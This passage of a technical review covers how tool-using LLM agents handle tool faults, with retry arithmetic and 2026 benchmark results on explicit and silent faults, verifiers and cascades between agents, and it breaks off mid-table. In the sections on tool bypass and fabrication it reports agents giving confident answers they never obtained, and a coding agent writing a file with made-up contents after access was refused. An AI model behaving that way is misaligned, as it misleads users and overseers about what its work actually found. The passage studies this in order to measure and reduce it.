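| Fault | Example for the rebooking agent | Usual persistence | Sensible response |
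|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The flight search sends no reply within 30 seconds | Transient | Pause and retry a search, but check the booking before repeating a change |
| Rate limit | The airline refuses the call because the agent has sent too many | Transient, though a daily quota lasts until the next day | Wait as long as the message asks, then retry |
| Server error | The reservation system reports an internal failure | Any of the three | Retry a few times with growing pauses, then switch to another tool |
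| Authentication error | The airline rejects the agent's access key | Permanent | Report the failure |
| Malformed or truncated data | The list of flights stops halfway | Transient if the connection dropped, permanent if the list is too long | Retry once, then ask for fewer flights |
| Invalid request | The airline wants the date in another format | Permanent for that request | Correct the call |

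The same error message can have a temporary or a permanent cause. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes time limits that are too short for long-running tools. The resulting timeouts look temporary but recur until someone raises the limit. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found public bug reports of responses too large for the model to read. Repeating the same call would not make the response smaller.

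To score an agent's response to a tool fault, a tester has to fix in advance which response will work. If faults come and go at random, a careless retry can succeed and a sensible one can fail, depending on whether the fault happens to clear. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns each task to one of three situations: the original tool works after a retry, only a substitute works, or nothing works and the agent should stop. It reports pass rates only for tasks that can still be solved, because the benchmarks' graders give no credit for stopping correctly.

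The hardest case is the timed-out change described earlier, which may already have gone through. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. A wrapper that checked the external state before each retry reduced these repeats. The final outcome can still look correct after an unsafe retry, so a success score alone may not reveal the error.

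Another safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique code attached to a request so that the server carries it out only once, even if it arrives several times. This works only if the agent sends the same key when it retries. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models the valid key along with an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times. The test covers only four synthetic software-engineering tasks, but it shows that a small change in wording can affect whether a retry is safe.

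### How much retries help

Suppose each call fails independently with probability *p*, and the agent or its harness retries a failed call up to *r* times. The chance that all *n* calls eventually succeed is

(1 − p^(r+1))^n

Rabanser et al. and Gupta both set their nominal fault rate at 0.2 per call. At that rate, the probability that ten calls all succeed on the first attempt is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With up to two retries per call, a call fails only if three attempts in a row fail, which has probability 0.008. The probability that all ten calls succeed then rises to 0.992^10, or about 92%, while the average number of attempts rises only from ten to 12.4.

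Retries don't help if the faults are permanent. If the ten calls go to ten different tools, each broken with probability 0.2, the chance of success stays at 11% however often the agent tries. Giving each tool one alternative, itself broken with probability 0.2, raises the chance to 66%.

Most systems will have both permanent and transient faults. The next table assumes that permanent faults never clear and that each retry after a transient fault fails with probability 0.2.

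| Share of faults that are permanent | Chance that all ten calls succeed with two retries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 91.3% | 13% |
| 100% | 11% |

So even a small share of permanent faults removes much of the benefit of retrying. Assuming that attempts fail independently is also optimistic, because an overloaded server is likely to still be overloaded a second later. If each immediate retry fails with probability 0.8, the 92% in the first row drops to 25%. Engineers therefore make software wait longer after each failed attempt, a practice called exponential backoff.

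### How agents respond to errors

Many models do not retry when they should. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters a failed call to a read-only tool and recorded the next action. After a transient error, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

Where the error appeared made a large difference. Moving it from the tool's reply to a note in the user's message led the same five models to take the right action almost every time. But this version also deleted the failed call from the conversation, and Llama-3.1-8B then kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again" stopped it in none of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed call was kept and the note came after it in a new user message.

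Woo and colleagues built the new-message version into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*. ToolMaze crosses explicit and silent faults with transient and permanent ones. Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models of 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32–70 billion. The software inferred the type of each error from its text and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of them. A version given the correct type of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher. The change had no measurable effect on a second benchmark, which compares the final state after several turns.

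Chen and colleagues' results for *Bench2Robust* also suggest that agents give up too early or retry badly. The researchers disturbed 40% of tool calls, usually with an explicit error and otherwise with wrong data. Scores fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, fell from 56.1% to 15.8% on one set of retail tasks. Yet no tool failed at random more than twice in a row, so a third attempt would always have got past an explicit error unless the test had blocked the tool on purpose.

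Chen and colleagues sorted that model's runs by type of fault. The model passed 6.2% of runs with server errors, 12.4% with timeouts and 33.8% with false facts in the data. Wrong data was not necessarily easier to handle, because in this test an explicit error prevents the tool from running, whereas a tool that returns a false reply still takes effect. An agent that never notices the false reply can therefore still leave the database in the right state.

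Matching the response to the fault should therefore work better than retrying everything. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compared the two on 100 simulated tasks. With a single recovery attempt, a harness that chose among responses such as retrying, repairing the call and switching tools succeeded in 94.0% of runs, against 85.3% for one that only retried. With the standard budget, the gap narrowed to 98.8% against 94.5%. Suresh Babu and Agrawal designed both the faults and the harness, which probably inflated its advantage. Common frameworks for building agents already offer retry handlers, but Woo and colleagues looked for controlled evaluations of them and found none.

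### MCP-Injector and its fault profile

Most of these tests use a mix of faults that the testers chose. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues tried to base the mix on evidence. They collected issue reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. After filtering, they had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussion threads by type of failure and persistence. Most threads described no failure, and 13,824 described one with a clear type and persistence.

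Of those 13,824 failures, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. By type, 71.2% were explicit error messages, 19.1% were wrong or malformed results without an error message, and 9.7% were long delays or missing replies. MCP-Injector, the software that alters the agents' tool calls, uses these shares as its fault profile.

Iannillo and colleagues used 25 tasks, each with the tools of one MCP server. They ran each task with every combination of two open-weight OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B), three harnesses and three conditions: no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector with the fault profile. Running each combination three times gave 1,350 runs, 450 of them with the fault profile. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 10, and unfinished runs scored 0.

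The average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 with the fault injector inactive to 3.23 with faults. Depending on the model and harness, 95–100% of runs finished when there were no faults and 88–97% when there were. Among runs that finished in both conditions, the score still fell by 57%, so unfinished runs explain little of the loss. The larger model did not keep a detectably larger share of its score without faults.

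On the first tool call of a run, the injector draws one entry from the profile. If the entry is permanent, the fault affects every later call to every tool. A permanent error message has a weight of 65.6%, so in roughly two runs out of three the agent could get nothing from any tool. Many of these tasks no longer meet the definition of a perturbation given earlier, because the agent had no working route to the answer. Much of the 60% loss therefore comes from having no tools, and better recovery could not have prevented it.

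### Differences between harnesses

None of the three harnesses automatically retries a failed tool call. The model decides what to do next, but how the harness presents the error and ends the run affects that decision.

| Harness | Runs completed with faults | Faults per run | Used another tool next | Retried the same tool | Stopped and answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 95–97% | 2.3 | 33% | 24% | 44% |
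| Plan-and-execute loop | 91–95% | 8.6 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 88–95% | 1.8 | 33% | 18% | 49% |

The plan-and-execute loop writes a new list of tool calls in every round, so after a failure it usually tries something else. LangChain and the OpenAI harness end the run as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call. Faults lowered results by 0.93 points more with the plan-and-execute loop than with LangChain (*p* = 0.048), and by 0.84 points more with the OpenAI harness than with LangChain (*p* = 0.074). Iannillo and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests and call this evidence suggestive.

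The ranking might change with a different kind of fault. Trying another tool is the right response when one tool breaks, but in this experiment it usually led to another broken tool. The plan-and-execute loop could rank higher in a test where only the first tool broke.

In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the agent never identified the fault as permanent. It typically guessed that it had used the wrong format, then varied the call slightly or moved to a similar tool. In 38 runs the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one case twelve times.

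### Runs without faults and answers without evidence

No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with the fault profile (12.2%). The agent made no tool call in 29 of them, and in the other 26 the injector selected an intermittent fault that never occurred. The 55 runs averaged 6.93 points, compared with 2.72 for the rest. Excluding them raises the score loss from 60% to 67%, but 60% is the fairer figure because discarding such runs can bias the result.

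Some agents gave plausible answers without tool evidence, which Iannillo and colleagues call tool bypass. They count a run if the judge scored its answer at least 4 for meeting the request but below 2 for tool use. With faults, 27 of 450 runs (6.0%) met these criteria, compared with 21 runs with the inactive injector and 16 with no injector, so faults were not the main cause. Only the OpenAI harness showed a rise, from 3 runs to 9, and it was not significant (*p* = 0.07).

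In one bypass run, the agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for meeting the request. Working from memory is harmless if the conversions are right, but an airline agent cannot get today's fares that way. Scores fell by 19% on the unit-conversion task and by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games.

The 6.0% is probably too low. In a run about upcoming AI conferences, the agent's tools failed and it wrote, "Since tool calls failed, I must rely on my knowledge." The judge gave it 9.8 for its use of tools, so the rule did not count it. Another agent told the user it could not reach the map service, offered another approach, and scored zero on everything. Scoring like this rewards agents for guessing instead of reporting the failure.

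*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found more fabrication. Agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs with faults, and 6–26% ended with a specific, confident answer that the agent had never obtained. The method of counting also matters here. Two judging models agreed moderately when they labelled the agents' behaviour (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much more closely when they compared the agents' answers with the correct ones (0.91).

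Woo and colleagues tested a coding agent, running on two models, that had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and test it. When the service refused access, the agent still wrote a file in 5 of 12 runs, with made-up contents. When a new user message restated the error, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The sample is tiny, but the change is easy to make and the result is worth repeating with more tasks.

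### Why the Princeton agents barely noticed faults

The MCP-Injector and Princeton experiments differ in almost every respect, which may explain why the MCP-Injector result seems to contradict the near-perfect fault scores that Rabanser and colleagues reported in the Princeton study.

| | Princeton study | MCP-Injector |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Brief errors on individual calls | Permanent faults (99.5% of those that fired), on every tool |
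| Who recovers | The harness clears most faults before the agent sees them | The model |
| Models | 15 commercial models | Two open-weight models |
| Score | Task solved or not, as a ratio capped at 1 | A judge's rating of the answer from 0 to 10 |

The main reason is probably that some faults persist through retries. In the retry arithmetic above, a ten-call task has a 92% chance of success if every fault is transient and an 11% chance if every fault is permanent, at the same fault rate.

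Scoring also explains some of the gap. When MCP-Injector's faults were active, answer quality fell by more than half, but the overall share of runs that finished, meaning that the agent gave some answer, fell only from 98.0% to 93.3%. That is a ratio of 0.95, which would look robust on the Princeton scale.

The effect of the models is harder to judge. Stronger models might recover better, but no model can look up a flight if every tool returns an error, so a stronger model would have helped little under MCP-Injector's permanent errors. Running the same agents with brief faults, with one permanently broken tool, and with all tools broken would separate these explanations.

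### Whether issue threads exaggerate lasting faults

The fault profile is based on public issues, so it should contain far more lasting faults than an agent would meet in use. A programmer whose search times out once will run it again and forget about it. If the search fails every time, the programmer files a report, and others can reproduce the problem and add to the thread. Iannillo and colleagues accept this limitation, call their mix a stress profile and do not claim to measure how often tools fail in operation.

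A rough calculation shows how much the bias could matter. The threads contained 12,616 permanent faults, 1,104 intermittent ones and 104 transient ones. If people are 100 times less likely to report a transient fault than a permanent or intermittent one, multiplying the transient count by 100 lowers the permanent share from 91.3% to 52%. A factor of 1,000 lowers it to 11%. Nobody has measured the true factor, and either value seems possible.

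To support their mix, Iannillo and colleagues cite a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions, in which engineers could reliably reproduce 61.4% of the faults. This suggests that lasting faults are common in software, but 61.4% is well below 91.3%, and a reproducible fault may not occur on every call.

Developers will normally notice a tool that never works and fix or remove it before customers use the agent. The permanent faults that remain are more likely to be sudden ones, such as an expired key or a changed data format, and would usually affect only one service. The assumption that a lasting fault disables every tool at once may therefore be less realistic than the 91.3% itself, although it fits an agent whose tools all depend on one server or one key.

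## Tools that return plausible but wrong answers

A silent fault is a well-formed tool result that is wrong and carries no sign of the error. For example, the airline's search tool can return a list of Saturday flights in which one fare is out of date. A timeout, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to stop and reconsider. Four common kinds of silent fault could each affect the rebooking agent.

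| Silent fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | The search shows a seat that another customer bought an hour ago | A fresh lookup, or a timestamp on the record |
| Wrong unit | A 50-pound baggage allowance comes back as "50 kg" | Knowing that airlines rarely accept a single bag above 32 kg |
| Truncated list | The search returns ten flights and drops the eleventh, which is the cheapest | A total count that doesn't match the number of rows |
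| False tool description | The description promises fares with tax, but the tool returns fares without it | The amount on the payment page |

In the last case the returned numbers are correct, but the agent misreads them because it trusts the description.

### Components that stop and components that give wrong answers

Engineers who work on distributed systems, in which many machines cooperate, distinguish components that stop when they fail (crash or fail-stop faults) from components that keep running and give wrong answers (Byzantine faults). A Byzantine component may do anything, including giving different answers to different callers, so a search tool that shows everyone the same outdated fare is a mild case.

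A system generally needs more backup copies to handle wrong answers than to handle copies that stop responding. Suppose an airline keeps two copies of its fare database. If one copy stops, the agent can use the other. But if one returns a wrong fare, the agent sees two different fares and can't tell which is right, so it needs a third copy for a majority vote. In general, a caller needs f + 1 copies to tolerate f that stop, and 2f + 1 to outvote f that are wrong. Copies that have to reach agreement among themselves may need more.

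A majority vote among tools is useful only if the tools fail independently. Three travel sites that read the same outdated fare feed will agree on the wrong fare. Repeating a call has the same weakness. A tool with a lasting silent fault returns the same wrong value every time, and an agent could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

### What an agent needs to notice the error

An agent can detect a wrong result in three ways. It can use background knowledge, as with the 50 kg bag. It can spot an inconsistency within the result (a booking marked "confirmed" with no confirmation number) or between the result and the request (flights for the wrong city). Or it can check a second source, for example by looking up a reservation after a tool reports changing it.

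Each of these checks has limits. Background knowledge catches only errors outside the ordinary range, so a fare of $140 that should be $160 looks normal. It can also mislead, since a model trained before an airline opened a route may take a correct result for a mistake. A result contradicts itself only if the fault changes one part and leaves another intact. A second source helps only if the fault doesn't affect it and it is at least as authoritative as the first. Even when these conditions are met, the agent may ignore the evidence, as He and colleagues found with the wrong return date.

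### When trusting the tool is reasonable

Suppose an agent has only one fare tool, and the tool returns a wrong but plausible fare. If nothing in the reply contradicts the fare and the agent has no other source, it cannot tell that the fare is wrong. Any rule that made it reject this fare would also make it reject the correct ones, so it would never book anything. If nearly all of the tool's fares are right, the agent's best policy is to trust the tool, and the occasional wrong fare is a failure of the system around the agent.

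The people who run the tool can fix this in ways the agent can't, such as adding a timestamp to each fare or having the booking tool check the fare again before it charges the customer. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) recommend in *ToolRobustBench* that tools report, in machine-readable form, where their data came from, how fresh it is and whether the call fully succeeded. With this information, an agent can notice errors it couldn't otherwise detect.

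When an agent can't detect a tool's error, it can find the right answer only by luck, so the altered task isn't a fair perturbation by the definition used here. A test that includes such errors measures the system as well as the agent. An agent might still do better by saying "the search shows $140" instead of "the fare is $140", but a grader would have to check for that wording.

### Errors that common sense could catch

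*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem, gave language models a calculator that returned wrong answers without any error message. The models often accepted these answers, but did better when warned that the calculator might be faulty. Errors in arithmetic are relatively easy to detect because a model can often estimate the answer itself.

ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail*, covers a much wider range of tools and tests newer models. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools for travel, shopping, finance and other uses. Nine models attempted each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault. The faults were either explicit or silent, and either cleared on a second call or persisted. A language model wrote the silent faults and was instructed to make them detectable by common sense or basic logic, without outside checks. They include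 a negative price, a total of ten items above a list of two, and a record last updated before it was created.

The benchmark scores recovery among the runs in which the agent met the fault. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route or correctly abandons an impossible task. These are the average recovery rates when the instructions warned agents that tools might fail:

| Fault | Clears on a second call | Persists |
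|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The average gap between explicit and silent faults is 37 percentage points, which means that silent faults removed about 62% of the recovery rate.

The first column gives the clearer evidence because calling the tool again fixes the problem in both rows. Agents recovered after 81% of error messages but only 28% of wrong results, so the difference comes mainly from failing to notice the problem. If agents that notice a wrong result recover as often as agents that receive an error message, they noticed roughly a third of the wrong results. The gap is smaller for persistent faults, probably because agents recovered poorly even from persistent explicit errors, which left less room for a drop.

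Without the warning, silent faults were close to fatal. The table gives task success in percent for four of the models:

| Model | No fault | Silent, clears: no warning | Silent, clears: warning | Silent, persists: no warning | Silent, persists: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 5.75 | 27.75 | 6.00 | 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 6.75 | 43.25 | 9.00 | 34.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 8.00 | 14.75 | 8.50 | 17.00 |
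| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00 | 3.25 | 9.50 | 2.25 | 6.00 |

The warning helped Gemini far more than GLM. The gains are too large to be due to chance, since each model's two scores on the unaltered tasks differ by at most 3.5 points. So the weakness that Sun and colleagues described persisted in much newer models, and a warning still helped. The two tests use different tasks, so their scores can't be compared to measure progress.

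The instructions may explain some of the low scores. Both versions required every fact to come from a tool call and forbade agents from replacing a tool result with their own knowledge. An agent could reasonably read that as an order to accept what the tools return. The version without the warning also told agents to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping, which was the only correct response to a persistent fault in the 100 tasks with no alternative route. This second problem does not apply to faults that clear on a second call, yet scores on those were just as low.

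The researchers tested the warning only in runs with a fault, so they couldn't tell whether it also makes agents reject correct tool results. Such rejections would offset some of the gain in ordinary use.

### Which stage fails when a result changes

To find where in a tool call the damage occurs, Zheng and colleagues divide the process into five stages: choosing a tool, understanding its description and required inputs, filling in those inputs, interpreting the result, and completing the task. They then alter the material the model uses at different stages.

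| What changes | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | An internal-looking code replaces a readable name | 91.8% |
| The user's request | The user adds a conflicting condition | 77.3% |
| Reports on how the call ran | Two attempts return conflicting results | 68.8% |
| The returned result | A value is stale or in the wrong unit | 45.5% |

Altered results did the most harm to all seven models, and even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in only 56.8% of these cases. Almost all of these failures began when the model interpreted the result. When the reports on the tool call were changed instead, about 64% of the failures came from an earlier mistake that only showed up later. Similarly, noisy tool results did more damage than noisy requests on the customer-service tasks in *AgentNoiseBench*.

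The 15,456 cases come from only seven models and 48 tasks on 16 simulated tools. Each model answered 42 altered versions of each task and four clean baselines. Every test is a single tool call, so the model can't look up a doubtful value elsewhere. Human reviewers checked 140 records and agreed with the automatic success score in 89.5% of the 86 they could compare.

Zheng and colleagues altered tool results by renaming or rearranging fields, removing evidence, corrupting values, or adding candidates that compete with the right answer. Missing evidence was by far the hardest, with 14.2% success. Some of these tasks were probably impossible, since 47 of the 48 most heavily altered cases were solved by none of the seven models. A person who saw only the altered result could recover at least part of the answer in 7 of 20 such cases, but the scorer would not have passed a partial answer.

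Without that group, average success on altered results rises to about 56%, still lower than for any other kind of change. Silent faults in the strict sense are mostly in the groups with corrupted values and competing answers, where success averages about 61%.

Rearranging the fields left success at only 46%, although it changed no values. In the Princeton study, similar format changes hardly affected most agents. The difference probably comes from the scoring, because Zheng and colleagues required the model to return the expected result of the original call, while a booking agent only has to find the departure time and use it. Their study therefore shows that models struggle to reconstruct a damaged result, which is a broader claim than saying they believe wrong values.

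Even the lightest changes to results reduced success to 62%, averaged over the models, and the heaviest reduced it to 22%. Success was also lower when Zheng and colleagues combined two kinds of change, such as similar tool names and competing answers. In one set of tests at medium strength, it averaged 44.8% with both changes and 62.1% with only the more harmful change of each pair.

### A verifier that knows what the answer should be

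A harness can check each tool result so that the model doesn't have to. Suresh Babu and Agrawal, whose recovery harness did well against explicit errors, also replaced some correct tool results with plausible wrong ones. They ran six versions of the harness on 100 simulated tasks, with 1,200 runs per version. The five versions without a verifier returned wrong answers that went undetected in 13.2–17.6% of runs. Retrying and replanning didn't help because no error message triggered them.

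With a verifier, the rate fell to zero and every task succeeded. But the verifier checked answers against the benchmark's own success criteria for each task, so it worked like a second source that is never wrong, which an airline doesn't have for tomorrow's fares. The result supports using checks to guide recovery, but it gives little indication of how often a real verifier would miss an error or reject a correct answer.

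The verifier also increased the harness's average number of calls per task by 79%, from 1.74 to 3.12. In the test with explicit errors, it added one call per task and left the success rate unchanged at 99.3%. A small trial with a live model was inconclusive because 29 of 30 runs succeeded without the verifier and 30 of 30 with it.

### The cost of doubting every result

A real verifier makes both kinds of mistake. Suppose that 2% of a tool's results are wrong, and that a check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 results:

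| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags, about a quarter, are correct. Right results are so common that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags. The check still cuts the share of wrong results among those the agent accepts from 2% to about 0.4%.

The same check would look much better in a benchmark. A ToolMaze task without alternative routes has about five tool calls, one of which returns the fault, so about a fifth of the results are wrong. At that rate, 80% of the flags would be correct. Tests with many faults therefore favour suspicious agents, and the only way to see how much the suspicion hurts performance is to run the same agents, with the same instructions, on tasks without faults.

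How the agent responds to a flagged result matters as much as the check that flagged it. Suppose a task has ten tool calls, errors in their results are independent, and a single wrong result makes the task fail.

| Policy | Correctly completed | Completed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every result | 82% | 18% |
| Abandon the task at the first flag | 49% | 2% |
| Confirm each flagged result with a reliable second source | 96% | 4% |

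Abandoning the task avoids most errors but leaves about half the customers without an answer. That may be right for a bank transfer but works poorly for a flight search. Confirming flagged results is clearly best in this example, but it requires a second source, which the agent often lacks. The extra lookups also take time and can trigger the rate limits described earlier.

Whether a check is worth running depends on what a mistake costs. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong result, *c* the cost of the check and *h* the cost of following up a flag. If following up always reveals the truth, the check pays for itself when

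0.016 × L > c + 0.065 × h

The left-hand number is the share of results that are both wrong and flagged, and the right-hand number is the share that are flagged, whether wrong or not. If a check costs one cent and a follow-up costs a dollar, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than about $4.70. With these numbers, an airline would check the fare and the date before charging a customer, but it would lose money by checking the seat map.

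## How one fault spreads through tool chains and groups of agents

In a cascade, one faulty component changes the later decisions of components that work correctly. For example, an agent that accepts a wrong fare may use it in a calculation and send the result to another agent.

A cascade from one fault can produce the same average number of mistakes as independent errors. If each step of a ten-step task independently goes wrong 10% of the time, a run contains one wrong step on average, and 35% of runs contain none. If instead only the first lookup can fail, in 10% of runs, and its error makes every later step wrong, the average is the same but 90% of runs are perfect. Fixing the lookup repairs every run in the cascade, while independent errors need a fix at all ten steps. To tell the two apart, a tester can correct the suspect value, rerun the later steps and see whether they come out right.

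### One wrong fare, from lookup to approval

Suppose a customer will move a Friday flight to Saturday only if the change costs $60 or less. The Friday ticket cost $120, the Saturday flight costs $160 and the airline charges a $30 change fee, so the true cost is $70. The fare search returns an outdated Saturday fare of $140.

| Step | What happens | What could catch the error | What remains of its origin |
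|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | The search returns $140 | A timestamp, or a fresh search | The fare, the tool and the time |
| Calculation | 140 − 120 + 30 = 50 | A fresh search, since the arithmetic is right | The $140, if the agent keeps its working |
| Written report | "The change costs $50, within the customer's limit" | A comparison with the price on the payment page | Nothing, because the report omits the fare |
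| Approval | A second agent confirms that $50 is below $60 | Its own search and calculation | Only the $50 |

Every component after the search worked correctly, yet the airline now either charges the customer more than the agreed limit or loses $20. The approval makes the result look safer, but it didn't test the part that was wrong. If the report had included the $140 fare and its source, the second agent could have repeated the search.

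### How checks and structure limit the damage

Suppose a wrong value has to pass *n* checks, and each catches it independently with probability *c*. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − c)^n. If the checks may all rely on the same bad source, with probability *s*, and can't detect the error when they do, the chance becomes

s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)^n

The table uses c = 0.3.

| Number of checks | Independent checks | 20% chance of a shared bad source | Always the same bad source |
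|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% | 100% |
| 4 | 24% | 39% | 100% |
| 8 | 6% | 25% | 100% |

Extra checks can never lower the chance below *s*, and they wrongly flag more correct values. If each check wrongly flags 5% of correct values, as in the earlier example, four checks will flag about 19% of correct values at least once.

A group's structure determines which checks a wrong value goes through. In a chain, each agent sees only what the previous one passed on, so a detail that one agent leaves out may be lost to all the later ones. A central coordinator can compare reports from several workers, but its own mistakes reach all of them. Peers that check each other, like tools that vote, help most when their evidence is independent. If three peers each get the fare wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong at most about 3% of the time if they search separately, but 10% of the time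 if they share one search result.

### One wrong detail in a tool call

A fault can also cascade within a single agent, because the agent often uses one tool's output to fill in the parameters of the next call. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) traces errors in these parameters to vague requests, poor tool documentation, irregular tool results and the limits of the model.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested the effect of one such error. Its benchmark, AgentProp-Bench, has 2,000 core tasks, mostly with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, and 300 shopping tasks. After the model wrote its first tool call, the test harness replaced one detail with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. In that case, the tool returned correct weather for the wrong city.

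Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models. Both runs in a pair used the same model and task, but one was altered. The share of wrong results was 52.4% in the unaltered runs and 74.5% in the altered ones. The alteration turned 286 correct results wrong and 47 wrong results correct, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one tool call and no call failed the format checks, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

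Agents rarely corrected the mistake. In 157 of the 286 newly wrong runs, the agent never repeated the call with the right detail. A monitor that reacted to tool errors did not help, because it stopped 3.2% of the runs with a wrong detail and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without one.

Two models' results barely changed, but this doesn't show that the models were robust. Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so the harness rarely had anything to corrupt, and over 94% of its results were wrong with or without the change. GPT-4o-mini mostly made calls that the tools rejected.

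The size of the effect also depended on the grader. Gurram's main results come from a program that recomputes the correct tool results and checks the agent's calls and answer against them. Grading by a panel of three language models showed a rise of only 2.5 points on the same pairs, because the panel's reference texts described the task without giving the answer. Earlier versions of the paper, beginning with *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026), estimated that an error spreads with a probability of about 0.62. Gurram withdrew this estimate, which relied partly on wrong final answers as evidence that an error had spread.

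The new figures still depend on the harness, which did not show models the exact inputs each tool required. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that total distortion grows at most in proportion to the number of tool calls, T, with chance deviations of order √T. The proof assumes that each step has a limited influence on later ones. Tests on open models matched the prediction. This is compatible with Gurram's result, because one wrong city can ruin an answer even if the error doesn't grow.

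### Lost and altered messages between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong*, a study from October 2026, tested messages between agents on 100 tasks in online shopping, shop administration, a discussion forum, software engineering and office work. It used three models and ran every condition three times. The main experiment introduced a fault into 15,882 runs. The faults included losing the request to the working agent. Others affected the later message that hands over that agent's evidence, which could have missing fields or altered content, be outdated, miss a deadline or never arrive.

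| Structure | How the evidence reaches the deciding agent | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Worker to verifier to deciding agent | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | Worker to supervisor, which also decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | As in Sequential, plus a direct copy from worker to deciding agent | 53.0% |

Despite its name, the Flat structure is a chain with a second path for the evidence, not a group of peers who check each other. The fault injector left the copy on that path intact. The second path raised success by about 66 points when the handover message disappeared, but by less than one point when the fault occurred before the paths divided. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handover, so the 53% reflects the value of an undamaged copy more than a general advantage of one structure.

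The grading also explains part of the very low scores. On some tasks, a run passed only if the evidence that arrived supported the answer. In one forum task, the agents gave the expected answer but failed because the message lacked three required fields.

Recovery depended on whether the agents could still get data from the website. In the shop administration tasks, 110 DeepSeek runs in the Sequential and Hierarchical structures lost a result from the site. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table from it, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs that received no other table all failed. When the final evidence message was lost, every matched run in these two structures failed, because the agents had already finished browsing.

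Some faults spread without any immediate sign of trouble. Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% continued normally after the fault.

| Fault | Failures with no immediate sign |
|---|---|
| Fields missing from a readable message | 76.2% |
| Altered content | 26.3% |
| Outdated message | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

The second path only slightly reduced these quiet failures, from 17.6% of all runs in the Sequential structure to 16.6% in the Flat one, even though total failures fell from 94.6% to 32.1%.

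The researchers then added protections that resent lost messages, ignored duplicates, and checked the evidence, fetching it again if it looked wrong. In a small test with altered evidence, they counted successes out of 18 runs, first without the protections and then with them.

| Where the alteration struck | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening handover only | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
| Handover and every recovery message | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
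| Every path | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

This is the shared-source problem from the calculation above. Checking and fetching again worked only while some path still carried good evidence. A run could also succeed despite a bad message. In another test, every faulted run in the Flat structure succeeded, but an agent had accepted wrong evidence in 97.2% of them.

### Faulty plans, roles and model replies

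*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced 15 types of fault into three existing systems. MetaGPT writes software through a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that sends faulty answers back for correction. Camel pairs a user agent with an assistant agent for web shopping. Each system ran with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. The scores below are the percentage of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solved with one.

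| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | Above 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An order to trust another agent completely | As low as 0% | 6–71% |
| A contradictory or vague request | At most 14% | 17–41% |

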